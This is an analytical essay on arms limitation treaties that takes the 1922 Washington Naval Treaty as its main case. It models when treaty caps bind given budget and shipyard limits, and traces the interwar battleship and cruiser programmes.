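# Arms limitation treaties that wrote down existing budget and material limits, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty onward

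## Background: budgets, capacity and what a treaty limit costs

In an arms limitation treaty, states agree to upper limits on a particular kind of weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set such limits for battleships. Half a century later the United States and the Soviet Union began to sign treaties that limited nuclear missiles and bombers. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. Since 2023 researchers have proposed similar limits on the computation that developers use to train AI models.

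Several of the governments that signed arms treaties could not have built much more than the treaties allowed, because their legislatures had stopped paying for it or their shipyards and factories were already full. Such a treaty is easy to sign, since the government gives up little that it could have had. The treaty can also become weak later, as budgets recover and factories grow. A limit that constrained no one in the first year may be a serious obstacle by the fifth, giving the government a reason to want to leave.

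*Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022) states the first half of this as a general rule, that arms control typically ratifies decisions states have already made. Costlow writes for a US policy institute that is sceptical of arms control, and he draws the rule mainly from the Washington treaty, so the rule is better treated as a claim to test than as a finding. Testing it requires a way to assess how much a treaty limit costs the state that accepts it.

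### When a cap binds

A cap is a treaty's upper limit on a quantity, such as battleship tonnage or the number of missiles. Slack is the amount by which the cap exceeds what a state has or would build anyway. A cap is binding when it stops a state from building something it otherwise could and would have built. The same cap can bind one party but not another, and it can begin to bind years after signature even though the text hasn't changed.

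A budget limit or a capacity limit can keep a state below a treaty's cap even without the treaty. A state has reached its budget limit when industry could build more but the government or legislature will not pay for it. It has reached its capacity limit when the buyer would pay for more but shipyards, factories or material supplies cannot deliver it.

The distinction between budget and capacity limits matters mostly because they end differently. A legislature can lift a budget limit in a single session, after an election or a war scare, and the rival may get little warning. New shipyards take years to build, and foreign attachés can watch the construction. Budgets also affect capacity over time. Sustained spending builds it, but yards that go without orders for a decade lose their skilled workers, so a long budget limit can leave capacity limited even after funding returns.

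### The cost of a cap

The cost of a cap to a state is the value, summed over the treaty's life, of what the state would have built above it. As a formula:

cost = sum over all years t of: δ^t × v × max(0, min(D, K) − L)

Here L is the cap, D is the force the government would pay for in year t, and K is the force its industry could deliver by then. Without the treaty, the state would have had the smaller of D and K. The value of one extra ship for one year is v. The discount factor δ is below 1 because governments care less about distant years than about the present one. The first year is t = 0, so it is not discounted.

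Suppose two states agree to cap their fleets at 100 ships each for five years. State A's yards could build far more than that, but its legislature will pay for only 90. State B wants 150 ships and has the money, but its yards can support a fleet of only 80 in the first year, then 95, 110, 130 and 150 in the following four years.

| Year | A's fleet without a treaty | B's fleet without a treaty | A forgoes | B forgoes |
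|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 110 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 90 | 130 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 90 | 150 | 0 | 50 |

State A forgoes nothing in any year. State B forgoes nothing for the first two years, then a total of 90 ship-years, 80 of them in the last two years. A ship-year is one ship missing from the fleet for one year. When they sign, A has 10 ships of slack and B has 20, so the limit restricts neither at first. A's budget and B's yards already keep their fleets below it.

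Discounting makes State B's loss under the treaty look smaller still. With a δ of 0.95, the loss falls from 90 ship-years to about 75. For a cabinet that expects to be out of office soon and uses a δ of 0.7, it falls to about 27.

The arithmetic leaves out a few features of real cases, including substitution, which means moving effort from a capped item to an uncapped one or getting more out of each capped unit. If State B builds submarines with the money it would have spent on more battleships, it loses less than the table shows, and State A gains less too.

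The value v also varies a great deal between weapons. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have widely renounced chemical weapons because they have less military use. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. A state can therefore lose little by accepting a cap, even one with no slack, if its generals do not much want the forbidden weapons.

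The treaty may also lower D. The formula assumes that State A in the example would have paid for 90 ships with or without a treaty. Costlow argues that a treaty can create expectations of further cuts, so that legislators refuse to fund even what it permits, and he cites interwar Britain and the United States. If he is right, a cap well above what a state would otherwise have funded can still shrink its fleet, and the formula understates the treaty's effect.

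### What the rival's restraint is worth

In return for accepting a limit, a state benefits from the restraint that the treaty imposes on its rival. In the example, State A gives up nothing and faces 50 fewer ships in year five. State B appears to get nothing, since A would have stopped at 90 anyway.

State A's limit is political, however, and one vote could remove it. Suppose B's planners see a one-in-four chance that A's legislature will change its mind and fund 140 ships from year three on. The cap then spares B from facing an expected 10 extra ships a year (a quarter of the 40 above the cap). If B values one fewer rival ship as much as one more of its own, it breaks even in year three, when it forgoes 10 ships. In year five it forgoes 50 for the same benefit, so leaving looks attractive unless it would provoke A into building. If B's exit made A certain to go to 140, the treaty would be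 sparing B 40 rival ships in exchange for 50 of its own, and the decision would be fairly close.

A state that is already building all it can has good reason to sign a treaty with a rival whose only limit is its budget. Costlow finds this motive in Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister in 1921, who told colleagues that because Japan was so much weaker, it would benefit from keeping the Anglo-American powers "tied down" to a fixed ratio.

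*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this bargain formally. One state may arm, and the other may monitor it and respond by counter-arming or going to war. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and they can share this surplus. The deal holds only if the first state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains. Its expected loss is the surplus it would forfeit multiplied by the chance of being caught, and its expected gain is what it would get from arming in secret minus the cost of doing so.

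Coe and Vaynman assume that the state would want to arm if there were no deal. They set aside the case where it would not as uninteresting, since nobody then needs a deal. A state under a slack cap is in that second case on the day of signature, but State B starts wanting to arm in year three. In the model, a capacity limit is roughly a low chance that an effort to arm succeeds, and a budget limit is roughly a high cost of trying. Both keep the temptation to cheat small, and both can change while the treaty is in force.

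Scarcity plays little part in their explanation of why arms control is rare. A deal needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring can expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. They think the interwar limits on battleships were relatively successful because spies could check compliance, so no government had to admit inspectors. Even when a treaty required governments to give up little, that may not be why they agreed to it.

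### High compliance and shallow treaties

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and Oran Young, found this record encouraging. They argued that punishment had played little part in it, and that most breaches came from ambiguous texts, weak administration or unforeseen social and economic change. They recommended better management through clearer dispute procedures, technical help and more transparency.

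Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that the record might show only that the treaties had required very little. They describe a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that an orchestra with a quarter of its former rehearsals makes no more mistakes than a better-funded one. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating limits that they expect to break.

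Correcting for this requires a measure of difficulty, which Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would be the share of the possible joint benefit that a treaty captures. Because nobody can observe that share, they instead use how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth in this sense is close to the cost of a cap, measured in ships or tons forgone rather than in their value.

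Shallow treaties need hardly any enforcement, but the need grows with depth. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if each side threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the payoffs chosen for the example, so only the general pattern applies to ships and missiles.

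In year one, the depth of State B's treaty is zero, so it needs no enforcement. By year five, under the same terms, State B has 50 fewer ships than it would like. Negotiators who considered only the first year and left out any means of enforcement would have designed the treaty for conditions that were not going to last.

Some of the clearest real cases come from environmental law. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that for most of their history the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, and it told one almost nothing about the treaty's effect. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so even the compliance was partly fictional.)

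The economic collapse of the former Soviet states produced what Raustiala calls "perfect, but coincidental, compliance" with many pollution treaties, because factories shut down and stopped emitting. He warns against drawing conclusions from such a snapshot, since the economies would almost certainly recover. The same collapse gave Russia a loose cap under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Meyer (2014) explains in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that the protocol measured cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy fell apart, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified.

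Measuring depth requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough methods, which are to take the situation at signature as the baseline or to extend the trend of the preceding years. They concede that both are crude, as the invented example shows. State B has 80 ships at signature, so by the first method a cap of 100 never reduces its fleet. If its fleet had been growing by 15 ships a year, the trend would point to 95, 110, 125 and 140, and the estimated reduction would be 75 ship-years, compared with a true figure of 90.

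Sometimes there is no usable baseline. The treaties that cut conventional and nuclear forces in the early 1990s looked deep to Downs and colleagues against either one, but the Soviet Union, whose plans supplied the baseline, no longer existed.

### What a shallow treaty can still do

If a treaty changes so little, it is odd that governments spend years negotiating it and then fight over ratification. The main reply to Downs and colleagues is that a treaty can be useful even if it has little effect on weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability between rivals, and military advantage, three aims that people tend to conflate as arms control. A cap set above what states would have built anyway does nothing for disarmament, but it may do a good deal for stability and military advantage.

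Reassurance is probably the most important of these services. Without a treaty, State B knows only that A's legislature has voted for 90 ships this year. A treaty adds A's promise about the next five years, which A can break only openly or by risking discovery. Treaties can also provide information if they require the parties to exchange figures or admit inspectors, although Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments will disclose least when they feel weak.

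Lamberth and Scharre think that states restrain themselves mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that legal form matters little. But they allow that a formal agreement helps states coordinate and be clear about what each expects of the other. A numerical limit in a treaty gives both sides the same figure to monitor. Meyer adds that even disputes over compliance can help, because in arguing about whether past conduct broke a rule, governments settle what they will accept from each other in future. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, makes a similar claim for the nuclear treaties, which in his view set rules for the competition and arguably kept the arms race from getting worse.

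The claim about reassurance is only arguable, because reassurance is harder to document than scrapped ships, and most of Meyer's cases come from environmental and human rights law, where states do not fear a surprise attack. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), for which Costlow writes, takes a less favorable view of settled expectations. It argues that hostile states will not limit the capabilities they consider critical, and that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On that view, hostile states will sign only slack caps, and the reassurance those caps give is false.

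Downs and colleagues make a more limited claim. They say outright that there is nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, and they grant that changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The same kinds of change can also undo cooperation. Their example is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which they saw weakening in the mid-1990s because the relative cost of such weapons had fallen.

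Whether a particular treaty fits any of this depends on the answers to three questions:

- What would each party have built without the treaty? Building programmes, budget votes and orders already placed are better evidence than what ministers said at the signing.
- Which limit applied to which party? A treaty between two states short of money is a different thing from a treaty between one short of money and one short of shipyards, even if the numbers in the text are identical.
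- What had changed by the time the treaty ended? Treaties end by withdrawal, which means formal notice under their own terms, or they simply expire. Sometimes violations wreck them first. If the budget or the yards had recovered shortly before, that is some evidence that the cap had begun to bind. A treaty can also collapse over a quarrel that has nothing to do with the cost of building, and then scarcity may explain why governments signed it without explaining why they let it go.

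## 1919 to 1922: the battleship programmes and the Washington treaty

When the First World War ended, three of the victors were planning large new battle fleets. The German navy was gone, so the United States, Japan and Britain now measured themselves against one another. They counted strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships of the period. (A battlecruiser carried guns like a battleship's but usually had thinner armour and more speed.)

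### Three building programmes

The American programme was the furthest along. In August 1916, while the country was still neutral, Congress approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers to create a navy as strong as any other great power's. By November 1921 the yards had finished one battleship, the *Maryland*, and were building the other fifteen ships, some of them more than 80 percent complete. Those fifteen would have displaced 618,000 tons in total. Three were sisters of the 32,600-ton *Maryland*, and the other twelve averaged more than 43,000 tons each. The government had already spent over $330 million on the fifteen, according to the printed speeches with which President Harding and Secretary of State Hughes opened the Washington conference (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes, 1921).

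Japan's programme was called the eight-eight fleet, for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The navy had wanted it since 1907. Costlow notes that every ship was to be less than eight years old, so Japan would have had to keep paying for two replacements every year indefinitely. The Diet, Japan's parliament, agreed to fund a full set of modern ships only in 1920, with completion due in 1927. By late 1921 Japan had finished the *Nagato*, launched the *Mutsu* and begun four others. It had assembled some material for two more, and the remaining eight were still only plans.

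Britain had stopped building capital ships after the war and cancelled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*. It now planned to build four G3 battlecruisers, followed by four N3 battleships with 18-inch guns. The Americans called the G3s "new Hoods" and put them at 43,000 tons each, slightly more than the *Hood*. Britain had spent some money on the G3s but had not laid any keels.

| Programme in November 1921 | Finished | Under construction | Not begun |
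|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1916 plan | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Japan, eight-eight fleet | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Britain, G3 and N3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The three plans came to 40 ships, but the navies had finished or begun only 22 of them, and 16 of those were American.

### Who could pay

The United States could afford its fleet. It had the world's largest economy before 1914, and the war also made it the leading trading and financial power. John Maurer reports in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that the American share of world exports rose from 12.4 percent in 1913 to 16 percent in 1929, while Britain's fell from 15.4 to 11.8 percent. Even the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, projected that the Americans could stay ahead in an all-out battleship race.

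The American limit was political. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson's administration proposed a second set of 16 capital ships, but Congress did not approve it. It's hard to say how firm this limit was. Warren Harding called for a big navy as president-elect in December 1920, and in his first months in office he seemed determined to finish the 1916 ships. Before the conference he told his secretary of state that he would talk patiently to the other powers at first, and if they refused, "God damn you, it's a race!" The U.S. Naval Institute, which quotes the remark, adds that he wanted an offer drastic enough to guarantee support in Congress if any European power balked. Harding seems to have thought that Congress would pay for a naval race if foreign powers forced it, even if it would not pay for one he chose to start.

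The British government owed a huge war debt to American lenders, and David Lloyd George, the prime minister, feared that the taxes or borrowing needed for a new fleet would stifle the economic recovery. His admirals still wanted to build the ships. In 1919 Admiral Jellicoe recommended at least twelve new capital ships to keep level with the Americans, and Admiral Beatty, the head of the navy, intended to resign rather than be in office when Britain surrendered its supremacy at sea.

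Lloyd George first tried restraint without a treaty. He halted capital ship construction, hoping the United States would slow down too. Lord Grey, his ambassador in Washington, was convinced that the Americans would follow a British example of modest naval budgets, but they kept building. Lloyd George had also pressed for a naval agreement at the Paris peace conference, even threatening to withhold British support for the League of Nations, and Grey tried again later in 1919, but both attempts failed. In the winter of 1920–21 the cabinet reluctantly concluded that Britain would have to compete if arms control failed again.

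Japan was under the most strain. *Japan's Budget* (Star, Christchurch, 1921) reported that half of that year's budget was for the army and navy, and that the cabinet called this the lowest sum consistent with national defence. *Cost of Militarism* (Waikato Times, 1921) relayed the same estimate from a Tokyo newspaper, which commented that even with this spending Japan could not compete with Britain or the United States.

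The money had come from a wartime boom, which ended in a financial panic in the spring of 1920. Government budgets kept growing for two more years, funded by bonds and other borrowing. According to *ワシントン軍縮体制および関東大震災の財務処理*, the Japanese Ministry of Finance's history of its work on disarmament and the 1923 earthquake, a new cabinet took office in November 1921, faced falling revenue, put off new projects and set the 1922 budget 110 million yen below the previous year's. Japan's delegates were still in Washington at the time. In March 1922 the lower house voted unanimously to ask for cuts in the army as well.

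*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an April 1922 article by an American writer, reprinted by Teaching American History, argues that limits on naval competition might save Japan from ruin. It even suggests that without them Japan might have had to go to war early to justify what it had spent. The claim about war seems exaggerated, but the fiscal argument matches what Japan's navy minister had been telling the Diet.

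### Hughes's opening offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, made the American offer on the first day of the conference, 12 November 1921, when diplomats expected a speech of welcome. He proposed that no one should build capital ships for at least ten years and named the ships that each of the three leading navies should scrap. He argued that each programme led to another and that "the race will continue so long as ability to continue lasts," so competition had to end altogether.

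| | New ships | Tons | Older ships | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

The American list covered everything under construction, including two battleships already launched. Britain was to give up the four G3s and its ships older than the *King George V* class. Japan was to scrap the *Mutsu*, the four ships on its slipways and the two for which it had only gathered material. It would also abandon the eight ships it had not started, which are not counted in the tonnage figures.

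The Associated Press report in The Tampa Times that day gave the total as 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four G3s, but the ship count evidently does not, since the lists add up to 70 ships with them.

The headline figure overstates what the navies were giving up. More than two-fifths of the tonnage was in older ships. The American ones were 13 to 20 years old, and Britain had already scrapped some of those on its list. The four British G3s had not been laid down. Most of the remaining tonnage was American, with a smaller amount Japanese. Of the new tonnage on Hughes's lists, 57 percent was American, and much of it was well advanced. The United States was therefore offering the largest real sacrifice, although it was also the country best able to avoid one.

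Hughes based the allowances on existing strength, counting ships under construction according to how far the work had gone. The Spectator (1921) reported that he proposed eventual ceilings of 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan. He wanted the same 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the conference could not agree on a ratio for these ships, and navies were soon competing in cruisers instead. Hughes didn't propose a limit on naval aircraft because anyone could easily adapt some commercial planes for naval use.

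### The final terms

Five governments signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, France and Italy having joined the other three. The text, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), names every capital ship that each party could keep. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Total tonnage also had a cap:

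| | Tons kept at first | Cap on tonnage after replacement | Full-size ships within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Britain | 558,950 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 5 |

The first column allows for a few new ships. Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, its newest battleship, which it had paid for partly with public donations, some from schoolchildren. It scrapped an older ship, the *Settsu*, instead. To restore the balance, the United States completed two sisters of the *Maryland* and scrapped two older battleships. Britain was allowed to build two new 35,000-ton ships and scrapped four old ones when the new ships were ready. The three ceilings in Hughes's plan each rose by 5 percent.

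France had asked for 350,000 tons, twice what it got. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the parties' relative maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of warship.

The caps are exact multiples of 35,000 tons because they describe a future fleet. Under the replacement tables, Britain, the United States and Japan would work down to 15, 15 and 9 modern ships only by 1942. Until then Britain could exceed its final figure, and Japan, which was nearly 14,000 tons below its own, could not use the difference. The building holiday restrained all three in the meantime. Apart from Britain's two new ships, none could lay down a capital ship until November 1931, and then only to replace an old one. France and Italy could start replacements in 1927. Navies could not get around the holiday by rebuilding old ships either, since the treaty allowed them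 to add only up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, with a few exceptions.

The treaty therefore froze a list of ships for the three main navies, rather than simply setting a generous limit above their existing fleets.

The parties had to tell each other when they authorised, laid down and completed each replacement ship, and give its dimensions. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers at 135,000 each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan. It let each navy build carriers from two ships it would otherwise have scrapped, as the United States and Japan both did.

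The treaty ran until 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice to terminate by the end of 1934, it would continue until two years after one did. Notice from any one party would end the treaty for all five, and Japan eventually gave it.

### What each navy would have completed without the treaty

A simple starting point is to suppose that each navy finished the ships it had begun or spent money on, and built nothing else. Adding those to the ships on the treaty's original lists gives the following:

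| | Ships on treaty list | Further ships begun or prepared | Total tons | Share of US fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 618,000 | 1,118,650 | 100% |
| Britain | 580,450 | 172,000 | 752,450 | 67% |
| Japan | 301,320 | about 255,300 | about 556,600 | 50% |

These figures combine slightly different measures of displacement, so they could be off by a few percent, but that doesn't change the overall comparison. The United States would have had a fleet 50 percent larger than Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. The treaty gave Britain parity with the United States and limited Japan to 60 percent of the American total.

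If Japan had also built the eight ships that were only on paper, at the same average size, and the United States had started nothing new, the Japanese fleet would have reached about 80 percent of the size of the American fleet. Japan's position without a treaty depended heavily on those eight ships, which it was least able to pay for.

Without the treaty, none of the three countries would necessarily have finished even the ships it had begun. The three sisters of the *Maryland* were the most likely to be finished, since they were the smallest and nearest to completion. The treaty let the United States finish two of them, so it lost at least one ship and at most thirteen. Congress would probably have finished most of the other twelve if Japan had kept building, and might have cancelled several if Japan had stopped.

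Japan would probably have completed the four ships on its slipways, later than planned, and possibly the two for which it had material. It is difficult to believe that it would have completed more than six, because revenue was falling even before the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked Tokyo and Yokohama and left the government with a huge repair bill. Britain might have built its four G3s, because the cabinet had accepted the need to compete, but it would surely have taken any excuse not to. The treaty let Britain build two smaller ships anyway, so its loss was somewhere between nothing and the difference between those two ships and the four G3s, with an outside chance that it also lost the N3s.

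This estimate is fairly firm for ships that were nearly finished but little better than a guess for the rest. The three programmes also depended on each other. If Congress had abandoned the battlecruisers in 1922, the Japanese government would have found it harder to defend its own programme, and Lloyd George could have avoided spending money on Britain's. A war scare would have strengthened the case for all three.

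In *Calculated Risks*, a study of arms control, the political scientist Bruce Berkowitz argued that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics ruled out heavy spending on battleships and limits would have come about without a formal agreement. Maurer replies that Berkowitz was projecting the nuclear negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s back onto the 1920s, and cites the failed talks of 1919 and Britain's decision to compete as evidence that success was far from inevitable.

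The failed talks show only that an agreement was hard to reach, and the dispute is over whether the fleets would have been built. Better evidence against Berkowitz is that Britain held back unilaterally and the United States did not do the same for nearly three years. During that time Congress kept funding 15 ships, but declined to start more. Berkowitz is probably right about the ships that were only planned, including half of Japan's programme, but his argument is weak for the American ships already under construction.

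Estimates of what the treaty saved are also uncertain. The United States saved the cost of completing, crewing and maintaining the ships it would otherwise have finished, but not the $330 million it had already spent on the American ships. Governments also spent money because of the treaty, for example on Britain's two new battleships and some of the cruisers that followed, and this has to be subtracted from the savings. Japan's budget fell by 110 million yen in 1922, but not all of that fall can be credited to the treaty, since the cabinet was already cutting spending because of the recession.

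### Katō Tomosaburō and Katō Kanji

Japan's delegation argued about whether 60 percent was enough. The navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed the eight-eight programme, led the delegation. His chief naval adviser was Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, who was not related to him.

The elder Katō had doubted for some time that Japan could pay for his plan. Sadao Asada, in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, quotes him telling a Diet committee in February 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it." Katō thought the world war had shown that armaments were of little use without industry and commerce behind them, and concluded that Japan's peacetime navy should be in proportion to its national strength. He believed that building more ships would ruin Japan financially and that the Americans would outbuild it regardless. He saw the essence of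 national defence as avoiding war with America through diplomacy.

Katō Kanji also started from American industrial power but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States needed fewer ships in peacetime because it could build a fleet quickly once a war began. Japan, with less industry, needed a large fleet from the first day and a decisive battle soon afterwards. He also argued that Japan had a right to equality as a sovereign state, and that 70 percent was already its greatest concession. He saw the offer as an Anglo-American attempt to impose an unequal treaty.

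The Japanese navy based its demand for 70 percent of American tonnage partly on intelligence reports. From these, its planners had concluded that the American fleet needed a superiority of at least three to two to cross the Pacific and blockade Japan, which meant holding Japan to 67 percent. A 70 percent ratio would leave the Americans just short of that superiority, while 60 percent would give them more than they needed. The difference between the two ratios was about 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the new 35,000-ton ships.

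The elder Katō's argument did not answer Kanji's point that the treaty capped the ships in service but not industrial capacity, so the side with more factories could outbuild the other as soon as the limits lapsed. This was a reason to want a better ratio, but it did not make a race more attractive, since the ships under construction would have left Japan with only half the American tonnage. Because 70 percent was not available, the elder Katō was choosing between 60 percent and the outcome of that race, and his financial case for accepting 60 percent seems the stronger.

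Katō Tomosaburō won by ignoring the navy's usual way of making decisions. He set aside a July 1921 paper in which a special committee told him that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 percent or more. Prime Minister Hara had chosen him to lead the delegation because no civilian could have restrained the navy. At Washington he cabled his vice-minister through a private channel and secured the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Tōgō, the hero of the war with Russia. Katō Kanji secretly sent the naval staff a dissenting telegram, but it had no effect. On the day Japan accepted, witnesses saw Kanji in tears, shouting that for him war with America had begun.

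Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the treaty for Japan without persuading the officers who would have to work within its limits. In February 1923 a revised defence policy named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy and treated a clash as inevitable. Katō, by then prime minister and seriously ill with cancer, consented to the policy reluctantly. He died that August, within days of the treaty coming into force.

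### Pacific bases and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Katō Tomosaburō thought American bases in the western Pacific mattered more than the exact ratio, and he accepted 60 percent in return for a concession on them. In Article XIX the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases, strengthen coastal defences or enlarge repair facilities in specified Pacific territories. For the United States this covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. For Britain it covered Hong Kong and most of its Pacific islands. Singapore lay west of the restricted area, so Britain could still develop a base there. For Japan it covered Formosa and several outlying island groups, but not the home islands.

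This made the 60 percent ratio worth more to Japan than it looked. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific would arrive with damaged ships and limited supplies, thousands of miles from its nearest large dockyard, to fight a navy close to its own ports. Asada judges that the treaty made an offensive war across the ocean infeasible for either navy. If so, the Americans got a ratio that was high enough, by the planners' three-to-two rule, to win a battle near Japan, but in return they accepted a serious restriction that made it hard for their fleet to get there.

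How much the restriction hurt the United States depends on whether Congress would otherwise have paid for fortified bases on Guam and in the Philippines. That seemed unlikely, since Congress had turned down Wilson's second set of ships. Even so, the restriction removed an option the navy might have badly wanted later, when Congress had become more willing to spend. It also left the Philippines exposed, and more battleships could not easily have made up for that.

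Japan worried about what else it might have to concede. The invitation to the conference covered Far Eastern policy as well as ships, and according to the American writer of 1922, Japan's militarist press called it the greatest calamity ever to overtake the empire. The conference produced a separate nine-power treaty on China. Japanese critics of the settlement saw the naval ratio as one part of a larger retreat.

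Britain also gave up its alliance with Japan, which since 1902 had helped protect its interests in East Asia and allowed it to keep most of its navy closer to home. The alliance was due for renewal in 1921. Americans disliked it because they might one day have to face both navies, and their delegates made clear that they would not sign a naval treaty while it lasted. Britain and Japan replaced it with a four-power treaty that included the United States and France. The four agreed to hold a conference if they quarrelled over their Pacific islands and to consult if an outside power threatened them, but they did not commit to fight.

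It is hard to be sure how much of this loss was due to the naval treaty. The British government had been reconsidering the alliance since 1919, and the dominions disagreed about it. As the United States and Japan drifted apart, Britain would have found the alliance increasingly awkward to keep in any case. But the alliance had been a cheap substitute for ships. Jellicoe had estimated in 1919 that Britain, acting alone, would need 16 capital ships in the Pacific to contain Japan in the first stages of a war, at a running cost of £14 million a year. The treaty left Britain with 20 capital ships for the whole world once its two new ones were finished.

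## 1922 to 1930: cruisers, the failed Geneva conference and the London treaty

The Washington treaty stopped the main navies from starting new battleships, apart from Britain's two, but it restricted smaller warships much less. A navy could build as many cruisers as it could pay for, as long as each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. (A cruiser is a fast, lightly protected ship that scouts for a battle fleet, or attacks and defends merchant shipping.) The treaty didn't limit the number of destroyers or submarines either. Over the next eight years the navies put much of their effort into these smaller ships.

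### Cruisers built to the limit

Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, traces the limit to the British *Hawkins* class. The limit suited the American navy, whose designers had spent two years on 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, the designers had decided that nothing smaller was worth building, given the distances in the Pacific. Brian Sullivan's chapter on Italy in Goldstein and Maurer notes that such ships were quite large for the early 1920s.

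Although the limit was high, it became the standard size for new cruisers, as StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, notes. Navies built to the limit because a smaller cruiser would probably lose to a full-sized one. Japanese planners reckoned that 8-inch guns had twice the firepower of 6-inch guns. Once one navy had ordered ships of the maximum size, its rivals had little reason to order smaller ones.

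These ships became known as treaty cruisers. Time magazine put their price at about $10 million each and counted those built or under construction in mid-1927:

| | Treaty cruisers, mid-1927 |
|---|---|
| Britain | 14 |
| Japan | 4 |
| France | 3 |
| United States | 2 |
| Italy | 2 |

By 1930 Britain had 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns built or under construction, and Japan had 12, four of them well under 10,000 tons. France and Italy each built seven between 1922 and 1940. In the United States, Congress had authorised eight in 1924 and another fifteen in February 1929, but work on most of the second group had not begun when the London conference met.

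The limit also affected cruiser design. The treaty measured a ship's displacement without its fuel, so designers could add fuel for longer range without exceeding the limit, but armour counted towards it. Many early treaty cruisers therefore had long range, high speed and very little protection. *Treaty Cruiser* describes American designs that stored drinking water in the overhanging backs of the gun turrets, where it balanced the guns without adding to the official weight. This relied on a generous reading of the treaty, which included fresh water for the crew in its definition of displacement.

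Italy went further and broke the 10,000-ton limit. The designers of its *Zara* class, which the navy began building in 1929, first wanted side armour 200 millimetres thick, but this would have put the ships almost 4,000 tons over the limit. They cut the armour to 150 millimetres and lowered the hull. The finished ships still displaced more than 11,000 tons, but Italy declared them as 10,000-ton cruisers.

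Coe and Vaynman's point about spies does not apply well to cruisers. An attaché could count the ships in a harbour but not weigh them, and the Washington treaty required governments to report the dimensions only of new capital ships and carriers. Sullivan thinks 10,000 tons was too little for a cruiser with eight or nine 8-inch guns and enough armour and speed. If so, the size limit constrained designs almost from the start, even though the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

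### Carriers, old battleships and submarines

The Washington treaty let each navy convert two of the ships it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, "in order to effect economy." The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan converted one battlecruiser and one battleship, and France used the hull of an unfinished battleship for its only carrier.

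The U.S. Navy's own history of the treaty suggests that the treaty may have encouraged these conversions unintentionally. The negotiators clearly intended to permit them, but may not have foreseen how valuable carriers would become. Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer cites the political scientist Hedley Bull, who warned nuclear negotiators that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. The conversions reduced the cost of the battleship cap for the American and Japanese navies by recovering part of what their governments had already spent on the hulls.

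Dockyards kept working on the old battleships too. The treaty set looser limits on rebuilding for France and Italy, allowing them to thicken side armour and fit larger guns. Italy eventually rebuilt four of its old battleships so thoroughly that Sullivan considers them almost totally modern, though he thinks the money would have been better spent on new ships.

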